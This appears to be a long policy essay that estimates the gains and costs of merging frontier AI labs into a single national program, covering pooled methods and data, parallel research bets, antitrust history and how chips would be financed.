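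A secret method could still be worth more to a merged program than to the lab that found it, because some methods have a bigger advantage in larger runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If a new method's advantage grew this steeply, it would be about 1.7 times as large in a run 3.5 times larger. Few methods seem to behave this way. Those that do may look unremarkable in small experiments, so a lab could have one without realizing it.

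### Data, practice tasks and tests

Data may be the most useful thing to share. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data contributed more than three times as much as better recipes. But *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) notes that most of the data behind frontier models is already public. It suggests that countries pool data from specialized fields and share the work of cleaning and labeling it. Most older web datasets also differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, so the labs' filtered copies of the web probably overlap heavily.

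The labs probably differ more in the training material they make or buy, including answers written by experts, artificial data and training environments. A training environment gives a model tasks to practice and scores its attempts, for example by running the code it writes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. The environments matter more now that so much of the improvement in models comes from post-training.

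Environments should also be among the easiest things to share. One that tests code will work with almost any model that can write code, whatever its design. If one lab has built good practice tasks for mathematics and another for office work, a merged program could use both. Evaluation tools are similarly portable. They could help staff abandon a bad experiment sooner, though they don't make training more efficient by themselves.

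A larger run would need more data, about 1.9 times as much for 3.5 times the compute if model size and data grow in equal proportion. Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering, because they can absorb mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small model. A merged program might therefore benefit more from the quantity of the labs' private data than from its quality.

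### Why methods don't transfer easily

jhallard contrasts methods with chips: a lab knows immediately what to do with new chips, but may struggle to use an improvement designed for a rival's architecture. Some models use all their parameters for every word, while others, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of them. A technique for dividing work among the experts is no help in a model that has none. Such choices also shape a lab's infrastructure and its staff's expertise, so reversing one takes more than new code.

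Even compatible methods need adjusting. Patel and Han had to tune the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, for different recipes and model sizes. Training with their version of GPT-3's recipe also became unstable on one dataset. Code written for one maker's chips causes further delays.

A lab can't add a new pre-training method to a finished model. Epoch AI assumes that even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A merged program would be planning a new run anyway, so it might lose little time on training. Testing beforehand whether the methods work together could take longer, since twenty methods form 190 pairs. Staff could skip most of these pairs, but a conflict might appear only in a larger run.

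Fear of leaks could also limit sharing. Brundage supports merging frontier projects, but he worries that if everyone inside knew every method, one leak could help an outside project keep up. He suggests testing whether the program could divide its secrets among different groups. Dividing them would protect the methods but make them harder to combine.

### Sharing without merging

The labs could get some of these gains while keeping their own chips and management, most simply by publishing their methods. Amodei expected American and Chinese labs that hadn't already found DeepSeek's efficiency improvements to adopt them soon. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes Chinese labs deliberately sharing knowledge through very thorough technical reports. Publishing takes little effort, but it helps foreign rivals as much as American ones, and the lab gives up its head start.

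Licensing could keep methods within a chosen group. But a buyer can't judge a secret method without learning it and, after learning it, has less reason to pay. A government could avoid this problem by paying each lab to contribute and having a neutral team test the methods. In AI 2027, China's nationalization starts with a way for companies to share information, and the full merger takes another year.

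Labs could also let one another train on their models' answers, which is called distillation. The recipient doesn't need to understand how the other lab built its model. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute a lagging lab needs several-fold, and about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to other models. The strongest lab would gain less, since it could learn only from models that outperform its own at particular tasks.

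A merger would go further than any of these, because staff could share failed experiments and help one another make the methods work. They would also have less reason to hold back their best ideas. But jhallard warns that forced sharing would hurt the labs' market value, which depends partly on their methods being scarce. If a voluntary exchange would provide most of the gain, only the rest of the gain counts in favor of merging.

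### A rough estimate of the gain

Suppose that methods improve threefold a year and that rivals match a lab's discoveries after about six months. Each lab's latest six months of work is then worth a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A merged program would start with the best lab's methods and add whatever each of the other four had found that nobody else had. If these unique discoveries make up a share *s* of each lab's recent progress, and the program keeps 70% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, then

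gain in effective compute = 3^(0.5 × 4 × 0.7 × *s*) = 3^(1.4 × *s*).

The shares in the table are guesses. The last column assumes, as before, that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Share of recent progress unique to each lab | Gain if methods multiply fully | Gain if 70% survives | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.17 times | Under 1 month |
| 25% | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | Nearly 2 months |
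| 50% | 3 times | 2.2 times | About 3 months |
| 100% | 9 times | 4.7 times | About 7 months |

A reasonable estimate of the gain from sharing methods is 1.2 to 2.2 times, most likely around 1.5. The last row is very unlikely given how quickly labs have matched one another. Sharing methods would be useful but would add less than pooling chips, which would probably save five or six months of total progress. These figures exclude the time needed to make the methods work together.

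The gain would be larger if secrets lasted longer. If rivals took a year to match them, the gain in the 25% row would be 2.2 times instead of 1.5. Faster software progress would make less difference to the time saved. Epoch AI's best guess is that software, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year. At that rate, the gain in the 25% row would also be 2.2 times, but the time saved would still be only two and a half months, because the labs would make the same progress sooner on their own.

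The largest unknown is the share of discoveries that only one lab has made, and an auditor whom all the labs trusted could measure it. Each lab would list its most valuable unpublished methods and how much compute each one saved. The auditor would then publish only how many methods appeared on more than one list and how much compute the others saved.

The labs could test whether their methods work together by repeating Patel and Han's experiment with current recipes and data. They would train one lab's recipe on another lab's data, at several sizes, and see whether any combination beat the best lab's own pairing. If none did, even in the largest trials, there would be little reason to expect a merged program to gain from anything but the pooled chips.

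## One program or several rival bets

Labs can only share methods they have already found. A merger could also change how soon they find new ones, because one set of managers would choose the research that five labs now choose separately. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide how many designs for a new aircraft to fund at once.

### Nelson's fighter planes

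The best-known analysis is a 1961 paper by Richard Nelson, who had been an economist at the research organization RAND. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells its main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter but can't tell which design will turn out well. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish a good one if the tests reveal any.

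| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months |

The second prototype saves time and money. The third costs a little more overall, but is worth it if the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, as Nelson assumed, while the fourth isn't worth it at that price.

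Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building at most three prototypes, one at a time, and stopping at the first good one would cost only $80 million on average but take 66 months. So the main benefit of parallel attempts is speed, which is also the reason for merging the labs' chips.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson concluded that parallel attempts make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only for small experiments, not final runs, so a sensible program would test many methods at small scale and then concentrate its chips on the best. It could still miss methods whose advantage appears only in larger runs.

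### Four teams with a 30% chance each

Suppose four teams try different approaches to the same problem, and each has a 30% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.7^4 ≈ 0.24, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. A merged program that backed only one approach would match them only if its extra compute raised that approach's chance from 30% to 76%.

The difference in speed can be large. Suppose each attempt takes six months, and teams that fail start again with new ideas that are just as promising:

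| Approaches tried at once | Chance of success per round | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20 months |
| 2 | 51% | 12 months |
| 3 | 66% | 9 months |
| 4 | 76% | 8 months |

A program that tried one approach at a time would wait a year longer than the four rivals. That is about twice the five or six months of total progress that merging the chips would probably gain. The actual loss would be smaller, because a program can usually improve its models in other ways while it waits, and more chips might shorten each attempt. A program that kept three approaches going would lose only about a month per discovery.

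The four teams lose their advantage if they all try the same approach, because their combined chance of success is then 30%. If they try two approaches between them, it is 51%. Scherer warns that a single organization may favor certain broad approaches, which makes its parallel projects more alike. But separate companies can also choose similar approaches. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, complains that leading American developers spent years building ever-larger language models, and fears a "digital monoculture" with shared blind spots.

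Rivals also do badly when success takes more compute than any of them has. By the estimates for the end of 2025, four of the five labs could have tried an approach that needed a million H100-equivalents, and the merged pool could have supported six attempts. If the approach needed two million, no lab could have tried it, but the pool could have supported three attempts, with a 66% chance that at least one worked.

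A pool can always support at least as many attempts of a given size as the separate labs could, because it can combine their leftover chips. Merging therefore doesn't force a program to make fewer bets, but there is a risk that its managers will choose to.

### How the Manhattan Project hedged

The atomic bomb needed more resources than most countries could spare. Britain made important theoretical contributions but couldn't support a full program while fighting for survival, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Popp, de Klerk and Reed used the American project's costs and staffing to judge what Germany could have done. They concluded that Germany couldn't have built a uranium bomb but might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive project by about mid-1940.

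The United States could afford to try several methods of making bomb material at once. An atomic bomb needed either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium enriched in a rare form called uranium-235. Scherer recounts that in May 1942 officials backed five methods and expected each to cost about $100 million. They later added a sixth, thermal diffusion. The spending figures below come from the project's accounts, run to the end of 1945 and are in dollars of the time.

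| Route | Main spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium: gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Uranium: electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Did the final enrichment for that bomb |
| Uranium: thermal diffusion | $16 million | Supplied slightly enriched uranium to the other plants |
| Uranium: centrifuges | Small; no full plant | Canceled in November 1942 |
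| Plutonium: graphite reactors | $390 million | Made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb |
| Plutonium: heavy-water reactors | $27 million for heavy-water plants | Kept as a backup |

Officials could not have picked the winners in advance. Scherer notes that the methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 gaseous diffusion and centrifuges looked best, but within a year the project had given up on centrifuges. The uranium methods also turned out to work best together. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes two management scholars, Lenfle and Loch, on how engineers unexpectedly combined competing enrichment processes into one. Rival companies would have found it harder to combine their processes.

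The Manhattan Project's managers kept supporting at least one approach that seemed unlikely to work, and the plutonium bomb came to depend on it. In 1943 the Los Alamos laboratory expected to set off both its uranium and plutonium bombs by firing one piece of material into another, as in a gun. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion, which squeezes the material from all sides, although many colleagues doubted it would work. In 1944 tests showed that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in a gun-type bomb. The laboratory then reorganized itself around implosion and tested an implosion bomb a year later.

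Thermal diffusion is a less flattering example for the Manhattan Project. The project had shown little interest in the method, and the physicist Philip Abelson developed it for the Navy. Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress in the spring of 1944 and persuaded General Groves to build a plant. The project could use the method only because the Navy, a separate organization, had paid to develop it.

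The Manhattan Project shows that one state program can make several large bets at once. It is weaker evidence that a program without competitors would do so, because its leaders believed they were racing Germany. The leaders of a merged AI program might believe they were racing China. But they would have to divide a limited stock of chips among their approaches, and they would see each team's failure as a reason to give its chips to another team.

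### Would managers keep the long shots?

Economic theory gives managers reasons to choose either one program or several. *Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025) reviews models of how mergers between competitors affect research. In a model by Letina, rivals choose some expensive projects because fewer competitors will be working on them, and a merger weakens that incentive and reduces the variety of projects. Denicolò and Polo show that a merged company may close one of its two labs when concentrating its effort in the other works about as well, so the chance of a discovery doesn't fall. In a model by Das and colleagues, separate companies hold back, hoping to learn from each other's attempts. A merged company has no reason to wait, so it makes the first discovery sooner, but it may then block a second discovery that would compete with the first.

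Many of these effects depend on a profit motive that a state program might not have. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, developed an answering machine in 1934, but the company kept the machine secret because it feared people would use the telephone less if someone might record them. A government lab would not have that reason to hide an invention, but its leaders might protect an approach they had publicly defended, or drop one that looked wasteful to Congress.

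A government can also create rivalry on purpose. In the 1990s the United States paid for competing prototypes before choosing the designs that became the F-22 and F-35 fighters. In *The Cutting Edge*, a history of American jet fighters, Lorell and Levaux (1998) favor intense competition among at least three companies. Forethought also thinks teams inside a single AI project might race each other.

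Splitting the compute among rival teams would lose much of the advantage of pooling it. If the program had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute and split it between two independent teams, each would have 1.75 times as much as OpenAI. With runs growing fivefold a year, that would bring larger runs about four months sooner, compared with nine months for an undivided program. With three teams, each would have less than 1.2 times OpenAI's compute, so the program would lose almost all its extra scale in exchange for variety. It could do better by letting teams compete on experiments and then giving the winner most of the chips for the final run.

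### What happened when Bell lost its monopoly

Real companies' records are a better guide than theoretical models, though few of these companies resemble AI labs. AT&T's Bell System was a telephone monopoly with perhaps the best industrial laboratory in the world. It is one of the most useful cases because the government intervened twice, in different ways.

In 1956 the government made Bell license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents for free, but didn't break up the company. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured follow-on invention by how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. It rose by 17% over five years, mostly because of young and small companies and individual inventors. It didn't rise in telephone equipment, where the main customers were still Bell's own operating companies, which bought from Bell's factories.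 Free patents did little for companies that couldn't reach the market. Publishing the AI labs' methods might likewise do little for newcomers if a national program had first claim on the chips.

The 1984 breakup went further and separated Bell's local telephone companies from the rest of the business. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that US patents in the affected technologies then rose by 19% relative to similar technologies. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies, and the number of narrow technical categories receiving at least one patent a year was about 9% higher. Bell's successors filed 24% fewer patents than Bell would probably have filed, but 37% more highly cited ones.

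Those results favor rivalry, but the breakup mainly let local telephone companies buy equipment from anyone. It didn't divide a research team into competitors, and companies outside Bell made the extra inventions. A merger of AI labs would cause the opposite change only if it also excluded outsiders, for example by taking all the new chips.

IG Farben, the German chemical giant, is a closer match because competitors merged to form it in 1925. After the Second World War, the Allies split it into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and some smaller companies. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that patenting rose strongly in the fields where the 1952 breakup had reduced concentration. IG Farben had run at least 25 laboratories, so it already had plenty of internal variety. Its successors became more specialized after the split. Most of the increase again came from other German companies,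 though, and Germany was changing in many other ways at the time.

### Big companies have their defenders

The strongest recent evidence for mergers comes from a study of the years 1895 to 1904, when more than 2,600 American firms combined into large corporations. Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas?*, estimates that these mergers increased breakthroughs, meaning patents that were both novel and influential, by 13% over the following decades. The increase was 30% in science-based fields such as chemistry and electronics, but breakthroughs fell by nearly 7% elsewhere.

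AI looks more like chemistry or electronics than like the fields that lost out. But Creanza traces much of the gain to the research laboratories that the merged companies set up, and the frontier labs already have those. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that defends large companies, cites an analysis of 95 studies that found larger firms to be more innovative on average. Its case is weaker here for the same reason, since OpenAI and Google are already enormous. A study of firm size also can't show what happens when a large company has no rivals left.

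Carlin, Schaffer and Seabright (2004), in *A minimum of rivalry*, surveyed nearly 4,000 companies in 24 countries that had recently left central planning. Over three years, sales grew by almost 11% at companies with one to three competitors and by less than 2% at those with more. Sales at monopolies fell by about 1%. The researchers are confident that a few rivals are better than none, but less sure that a few are better than many. Selling goods in these economies is very different from training language models, but the pattern suggests that going from five labs to two or three might do little harm, and that losing the last rival would do the most.

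### Which AI lab tried what first?

The main advances in language models came from different labs. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI did the most to turn it into large, general text generators. Google demonstrated a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not widely released it by November 2022. It moved much faster after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that month.

Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, spread slowly. Google researchers published a large one in 2017 and one with over a trillion parameters in 2021. The French company Mistral released a popular sparse model in 2023, and DeepSeek used a refined version of the design in its V3 model in 2024. Meta stayed with dense models for Llama 3 that year, partly because they were more stable to train, and switched only with Llama 4 in April 2025. If Meta's managers had been running a single national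 program in 2024, they might have held back sparse models everywhere, whereas Google's managers would probably have adopted them early.

With reasoning models, the gap was only months. Google released an experimental model three months after OpenAI's o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released a reasoning model that February. Other labs could hardly have moved so fast without having already done some of the groundwork. Even if OpenAI had never tried the idea, another lab would probably have had a reasoning model within a year. Rivalry seems to have saved only months in this case, but that is about as much as merging the labs' chips might save.

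In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been working separately while sharing the company's chips. The combined lab released its first Gemini model that December and was at the frontier by 2025. Merging didn't stop the lab from reaching the frontier, but it still had to catch up with a rival, OpenAI.

### Rivals repeat each other's work

The strongest argument for a single program is that it would avoid duplicated research. Scherer simulated research projects as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 targets. After 100 throws, about 36 darts had landed on targets that were already hit, whereas a coordinated thrower could have hit all 100 targets.

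How much the labs repeat each other's work depends on how many good ideas there are to try. Suppose five labs each pick 100 experiments at random from the same list. If the list has 200 entries, they cover nearly all of it, but about 60% of their 500 experiments are repeats. If the list has 2,000 entries, only about 10% are. Real labs don't choose at random, and they read the same papers and hire from one another, so they probably overlap more than this. A merged program could avoid the repeats and use those chips to test untried ideas.

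Copying is less of a problem than it sounds, because if the other labs can reproduce a success within months, only one of the four teams in the earlier example has to succeed for all of them to benefit. Quick copying does reduce the reward for going first, as in Das and colleagues' model. Labs copy successes much more easily than they learn from one another's failures, so sharing failures is one of the clearest gains from a merger.

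### Looking for the ideas that labs turned down

Researchers could use the labs' records to test whether variety or duplication matters more. They could take the 20 methods that have improved frontier models most since 2020 and check what the other labs were doing when one lab got each method to work. If most of the others were already testing the same method, a merger would have lost little and saved a lot of chips. If most had considered the method and rejected it, a single program would probably have rejected it too, and the benefits of rivalry far outweighed the duplicated experiments.

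Google could do a smaller version of this now. It knows which projects it closed when it merged Brain and DeepMind, and which of those ideas later worked at another company. If several did, a national program should give some teams chips that its managers can't take back.

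## Who pays for the next chips

A merged program would soon need new chips, however it divided its existing ones among teams. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a government that seized every chip in the world today and bought no more would hold only about 15% of the world's capacity two years later. After the first large run, who pays for new chips therefore matters more than who owns the existing ones. Private companies and investors currently pay for nearly all new chips.

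### Profits, loans and promises

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. The companies' plans have grown since. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

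Until recently, these companies could pay for all this from their profits. But Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing only 23%. It expected spending to exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. By then, Amazon, Google and Meta were all spending more than they took in.

Investors have covered the difference so far. The same five companies raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds in roughly the first five months of 2026, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They have also committed to spend $1.3 trillion on leases and $1.9 trillion on other orders, according to Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026), though some of the leases run for 30 years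 and some of the money isn't for data centers.

The labs' customers pay a growing share of the cost. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, but the company still expected to lose $14 billion this year, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Labs therefore also need investors, and lenders who will accept a promise of future payments.

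Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic used such a promise to get chips. Anthropic agreed to lease more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs for five years. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy the machines and repay the loans from Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom, which profits from making the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of those lenders accepted 5.75% interest. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion, who have no such protection and are repaid last, wanted 8.5%.

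A takeover could disrupt this funding if customers left, shareholders refused to buy new shares, or lenders doubted that a lab under government control would honor a five-year lease.

### An Apollo budget every three and a half months

Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized program would spend $244 billion a year. The four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spend that much every three and a half months at their latest pace. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the whole Apollo program cost $250–300 billion, adjusted for inflation (TechRadar, citing Reuters).

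The comparison is a little unfair because Amazon's spending also covers warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Epoch AI's narrower measure puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, compared with 0.8% for Apollo. A merged program also wouldn't have to replace the chips that serve everyone else. If the five labs get 40–50% of the almost $1 trillion the world is spending this year, matching their part would cost $400–500 billion. A state that displaced the labs' private investors would therefore need to spend about 1.6 to 2 times the Apollo budget just to keep pace in 2026, and more in 2027.

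To see how soon a shortfall would matter, suppose the five labs merge at the end of 2026 with nearly 21 million H100-equivalents, 7 million of them from OpenAI. After that, the program buys chips only with public money, at the prices Berg and Ho assume. The table compares the program's year-end stock with what OpenAI might have had by itself, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
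|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged program spending $244 billion a year | 21 | 28 | 38 | 50 |
| Merged program spending $670 billion a year | 21 | 41 | 67 | 100 |
| OpenAI alone, doubling each year | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| OpenAI alone, tripling each year | 7 | 21 | 63 | 188 |

On an Apollo budget, the program falls behind OpenAI during 2028 if OpenAI would have tripled its compute each year, and during 2029 if it would have doubled it. Doubling is more realistic by then, since OpenAI would need nearly $900 billion of hardware to triple its compute in 2028. But the table also overstates the program's compute, because it leaves out the failure of old chips and assumes that 80% of the money goes to hardware. Google put only 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking. At that share, the program would add about a fifth fewer chips each year.

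These dates are less precise than the break-even formula for a head start makes them look, because nobody knows how much money private investors would withdraw. If half the private money stayed, adding an Apollo-sized budget might be enough.

### Why investors might leave before anyone takes anything

An investor who thinks the government may seize a data center will pay less for it today. The same goes for shares in a lab, and jhallard's sequence of falling valuations and bailouts starts with this fear. Its effect on borrowing is easy to estimate. If lenders see a yearly chance *h* of a takeover in which they would lose a share *L* of their money, they need extra interest of about

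*h* × *L*.

A 10% annual chance of a 40% loss would add four percentage points to the interest rate, raising it from 8.5% to more than 12% on Anthropic's riskiest debt. If lenders were sure of full compensation, *L* would be zero and they would have no reason to charge more.

A threat of seizure can be expensive even if it is never carried out, because it can delay construction. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. An 11% chance of a seizure that paid investors half of the data center's value would cost them about as much on average.

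The damage to the supply of chips would take time to appear. American projects need about 24 months from approval to running chips, so many of the sites that investors abandoned out of fear in 2027 would not have opened until 2029 anyway. The extra compute from a merger would arrive much earlier. A government would have to consider how investors would react if it wanted to stay ahead for several years, but might not if it wanted one very large run as soon as possible.

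### Farmers, factories and oil wells

Economists have found that fear of losing property reduces investment, though in places very different from Silicon Valley. For *Property Rights and Finance* (2002), Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff surveyed new companies in post-communist countries. They found that owners who felt their property was insecure reinvested less of their profits, even when they could get bank loans, and that this insecurity held back investment more than a lack of cash did.

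Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), in *Hazards of Expropriation*, studied farmers in northeast China whose villages sometimes reassigned land. Farmers used less organic fertilizer, which improves soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. But the researchers calculated that secure tenure would have raised efficiency only minimally. If AI investors behave the same way, they will cut back most on assets that take longest to pay off. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centers between seven and 40, so investment in buildings and power supplies might fall more than investment in chips.

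Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) that governments seized oil companies more often when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. American institutions are strong by comparison, but a government would probably want AI labs most when they had become most valuable. If it seized them then, investors who had put up money for a small chance of enormous profits would lose those profits.

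### Investors didn't run from Anthropic

The clearest test so far came on February 27, 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its software. The company had recently raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and Fortune (2026) warned that the blacklisting could devastate its investors. Axios journalist Dan Primack predicted that as much as $60 billion of new investment could be at risk, according to Sherwood News' *After tussle with Pentagon, Anthropic’s $60 billion worth of recent investments*.

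About three months later, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of roughly $965 billion (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). This is evidence against the idea that official hostility quickly drives investors away. The threats may still have reduced what investors were willing to pay, since Anthropic's revenue was growing even faster than its valuation. The government had also threatened Anthropic's sales and its freedom to set terms, not its investors' ownership.

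In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give a public fund votes and board seats. Trump's idea of government stakes, which he raised on June 5, was voluntary and much smaller. Industry sources put the likely donation at 1–5% (Fortune, 2026), and Moon (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested 5% from each leading company.

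The Nasdaq, the stock index with the most technology companies, fell 4% on the day Trump spoke, but Roytburg (2026), in *The AI trade’s worst day in a year became a buying opportunity*, attributes the fall to a strong jobs report that made traders expect higher interest rates. By midday on Monday, the chipmakers that had fallen furthest were up 6.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most affected, had no listed shares and so no market price.

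Spending plans are a better guide than one bad Friday. The four large companies raised their combined forecast for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, despite what politicians said in between. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, says he had spent six months telling technology executives that the government would nationalize them. Either they didn't believe him or they thought the profits were worth the risk.

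### Shares that rose when the government bought in

The Trump administration held stakes in about 20 companies by June, according to the Cato Institute. *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026) tracks the share prices of three of them.

| Company | Federal stake | First reaction | Change by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Steady rise | Up over 300%, but 37% below its June peak |
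| MP Materials | $400 million | Up over 150% in five weeks | Up 87% |
| Trilogy Metals | 10% | From $2.09 to $10.60 in days | Up 73%, at $3.62 |

Investors don't treat every government stake as the first step toward seizure. But Trilogy also got approval for a road to its mining claims, MP Materials got a guaranteed minimum price for its rare earths from the Pentagon, and Intel benefited from the enormous demand for AI chips. Unsurprisingly, the share prices show that investors like government support.

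The Intel deal did involve pressure. Fortune (2026) notes that when Trump negotiated the stake, the government had not yet delivered the large grants it had promised Intel. A shareholder lawsuit calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure and seeks to undo it. But one Intel investor told Rami and Griffin that he had held off buying more shares because the government might have to leave and Intel would lose it as a partner.

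Some labs may want the state as a partner for the same reason. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

Even Sanders's plan might do less harm to future investment than its size suggests. Suppose Anthropic issued new shares to the public fund until the fund owned half of the company. Earlier investors would lose half of their stake. But the whole company could still be worth $965 billion, and someone who then invested $65 billion would get the same 6.7% as before. A truly one-time tax would fall on people who had already invested. New investors would stay away only if they expected a second tax or thought the fund's votes would make the company less profitable. However, a government that has taken half of an industry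 once may struggle to convince them that it won't do so again.

### Thierer's objection

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects small government stakes in AI companies as well as large ones. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, and thinks both replace competition with political decisions. He argues that markets discover what works by letting many companies try things and fail, but that once the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would deal with worries about AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

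His argument matters for investment because investors would follow those decisions. They would have to consider which lab the White House favored as well as which had the best model. A strategist quoted by Rami and Griffin similarly worries that share prices will suffer in the long run if the government gains control over business decisions and investors base their choices on politics.

Thierer is more convincing about state control than about small state stakes. A 5% shareholder without special rights can't tell OpenAI which experiments to run, and the record so far doesn't show that such stakes deter investment. But that record is short and includes no frontier labs.

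### Could the government keep the money coming?

Defenders of a merger can point out that the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. If investors trusted that protection, they would demand little extra interest. But they might not trust it completely, because lawsuits over the right price could take years and courts might not treat every order about whose work runs in a data center as a taking.

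The government would also have to fund compensation. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. Buying OpenAI at that price and Anthropic at its latest valuation would cost about $1.8 trillion, more than seven years of the Apollo budget. Taking only the labs' chips would be cheaper, since their 21 million H100-equivalents would cost around $700 billion new at Berg and Ho's prices, and less secondhand. But that could still use up to three years' budget without adding any chips, so unless Congress funded both, a government would have to choose between paying compensation to reassure investors and buying new hardware.

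The government could avoid much of this by promising to buy computing time instead of taking over any assets. Lenders already accept Anthropic's promise of five years of payments. They charge less when Broadcom backs it, and would presumably charge even less if the US Treasury did. But Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. While private money is plentiful, a federal guarantee would mostly make the same chips cheaper to finance.

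A guarantee would be worth far more in a slump. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the current spending may never pay off, and investors could leave even if the government did nothing to drive them away. A program with even $244 billion a year might then be the largest buyer left. The case for merging on an Apollo budget is therefore much stronger after a crash than during a boom.

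During the Second World War, the US government paid for arms factories without managing them. In 1940 many American companies didn't want to build factories that would be useless once the war ended. A federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for the factories, kept ownership and leased them to companies to run. Ford ran one of the best known, the Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit. A similar agency could buy chips and lease them to a merged lab, or to several competing ones, and leave the researchers and managers in place.

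Even if officials ran the labs well, the problem of cost would remain. The wartime government paid for factories that companies wouldn't build. Today's companies are building data centers as fast as they can find power for them, and much of a public budget could therefore replace private spending. The program would end up with more chips only if the government added to what the companies spend, or waited until they stopped building.

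### Putting a price on the fear

Researchers could soon use share prices to measure how much investors fear a takeover. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. Once its shares trade, researchers could compare their price changes with those of cloud companies that don't own a frontier lab in the hour after each official threat, before jobs reports and earnings also affect prices. If Anthropic's shares barely moved when a president seriously proposed a takeover, the case that nationalization would scare off private investors would be much weaker.

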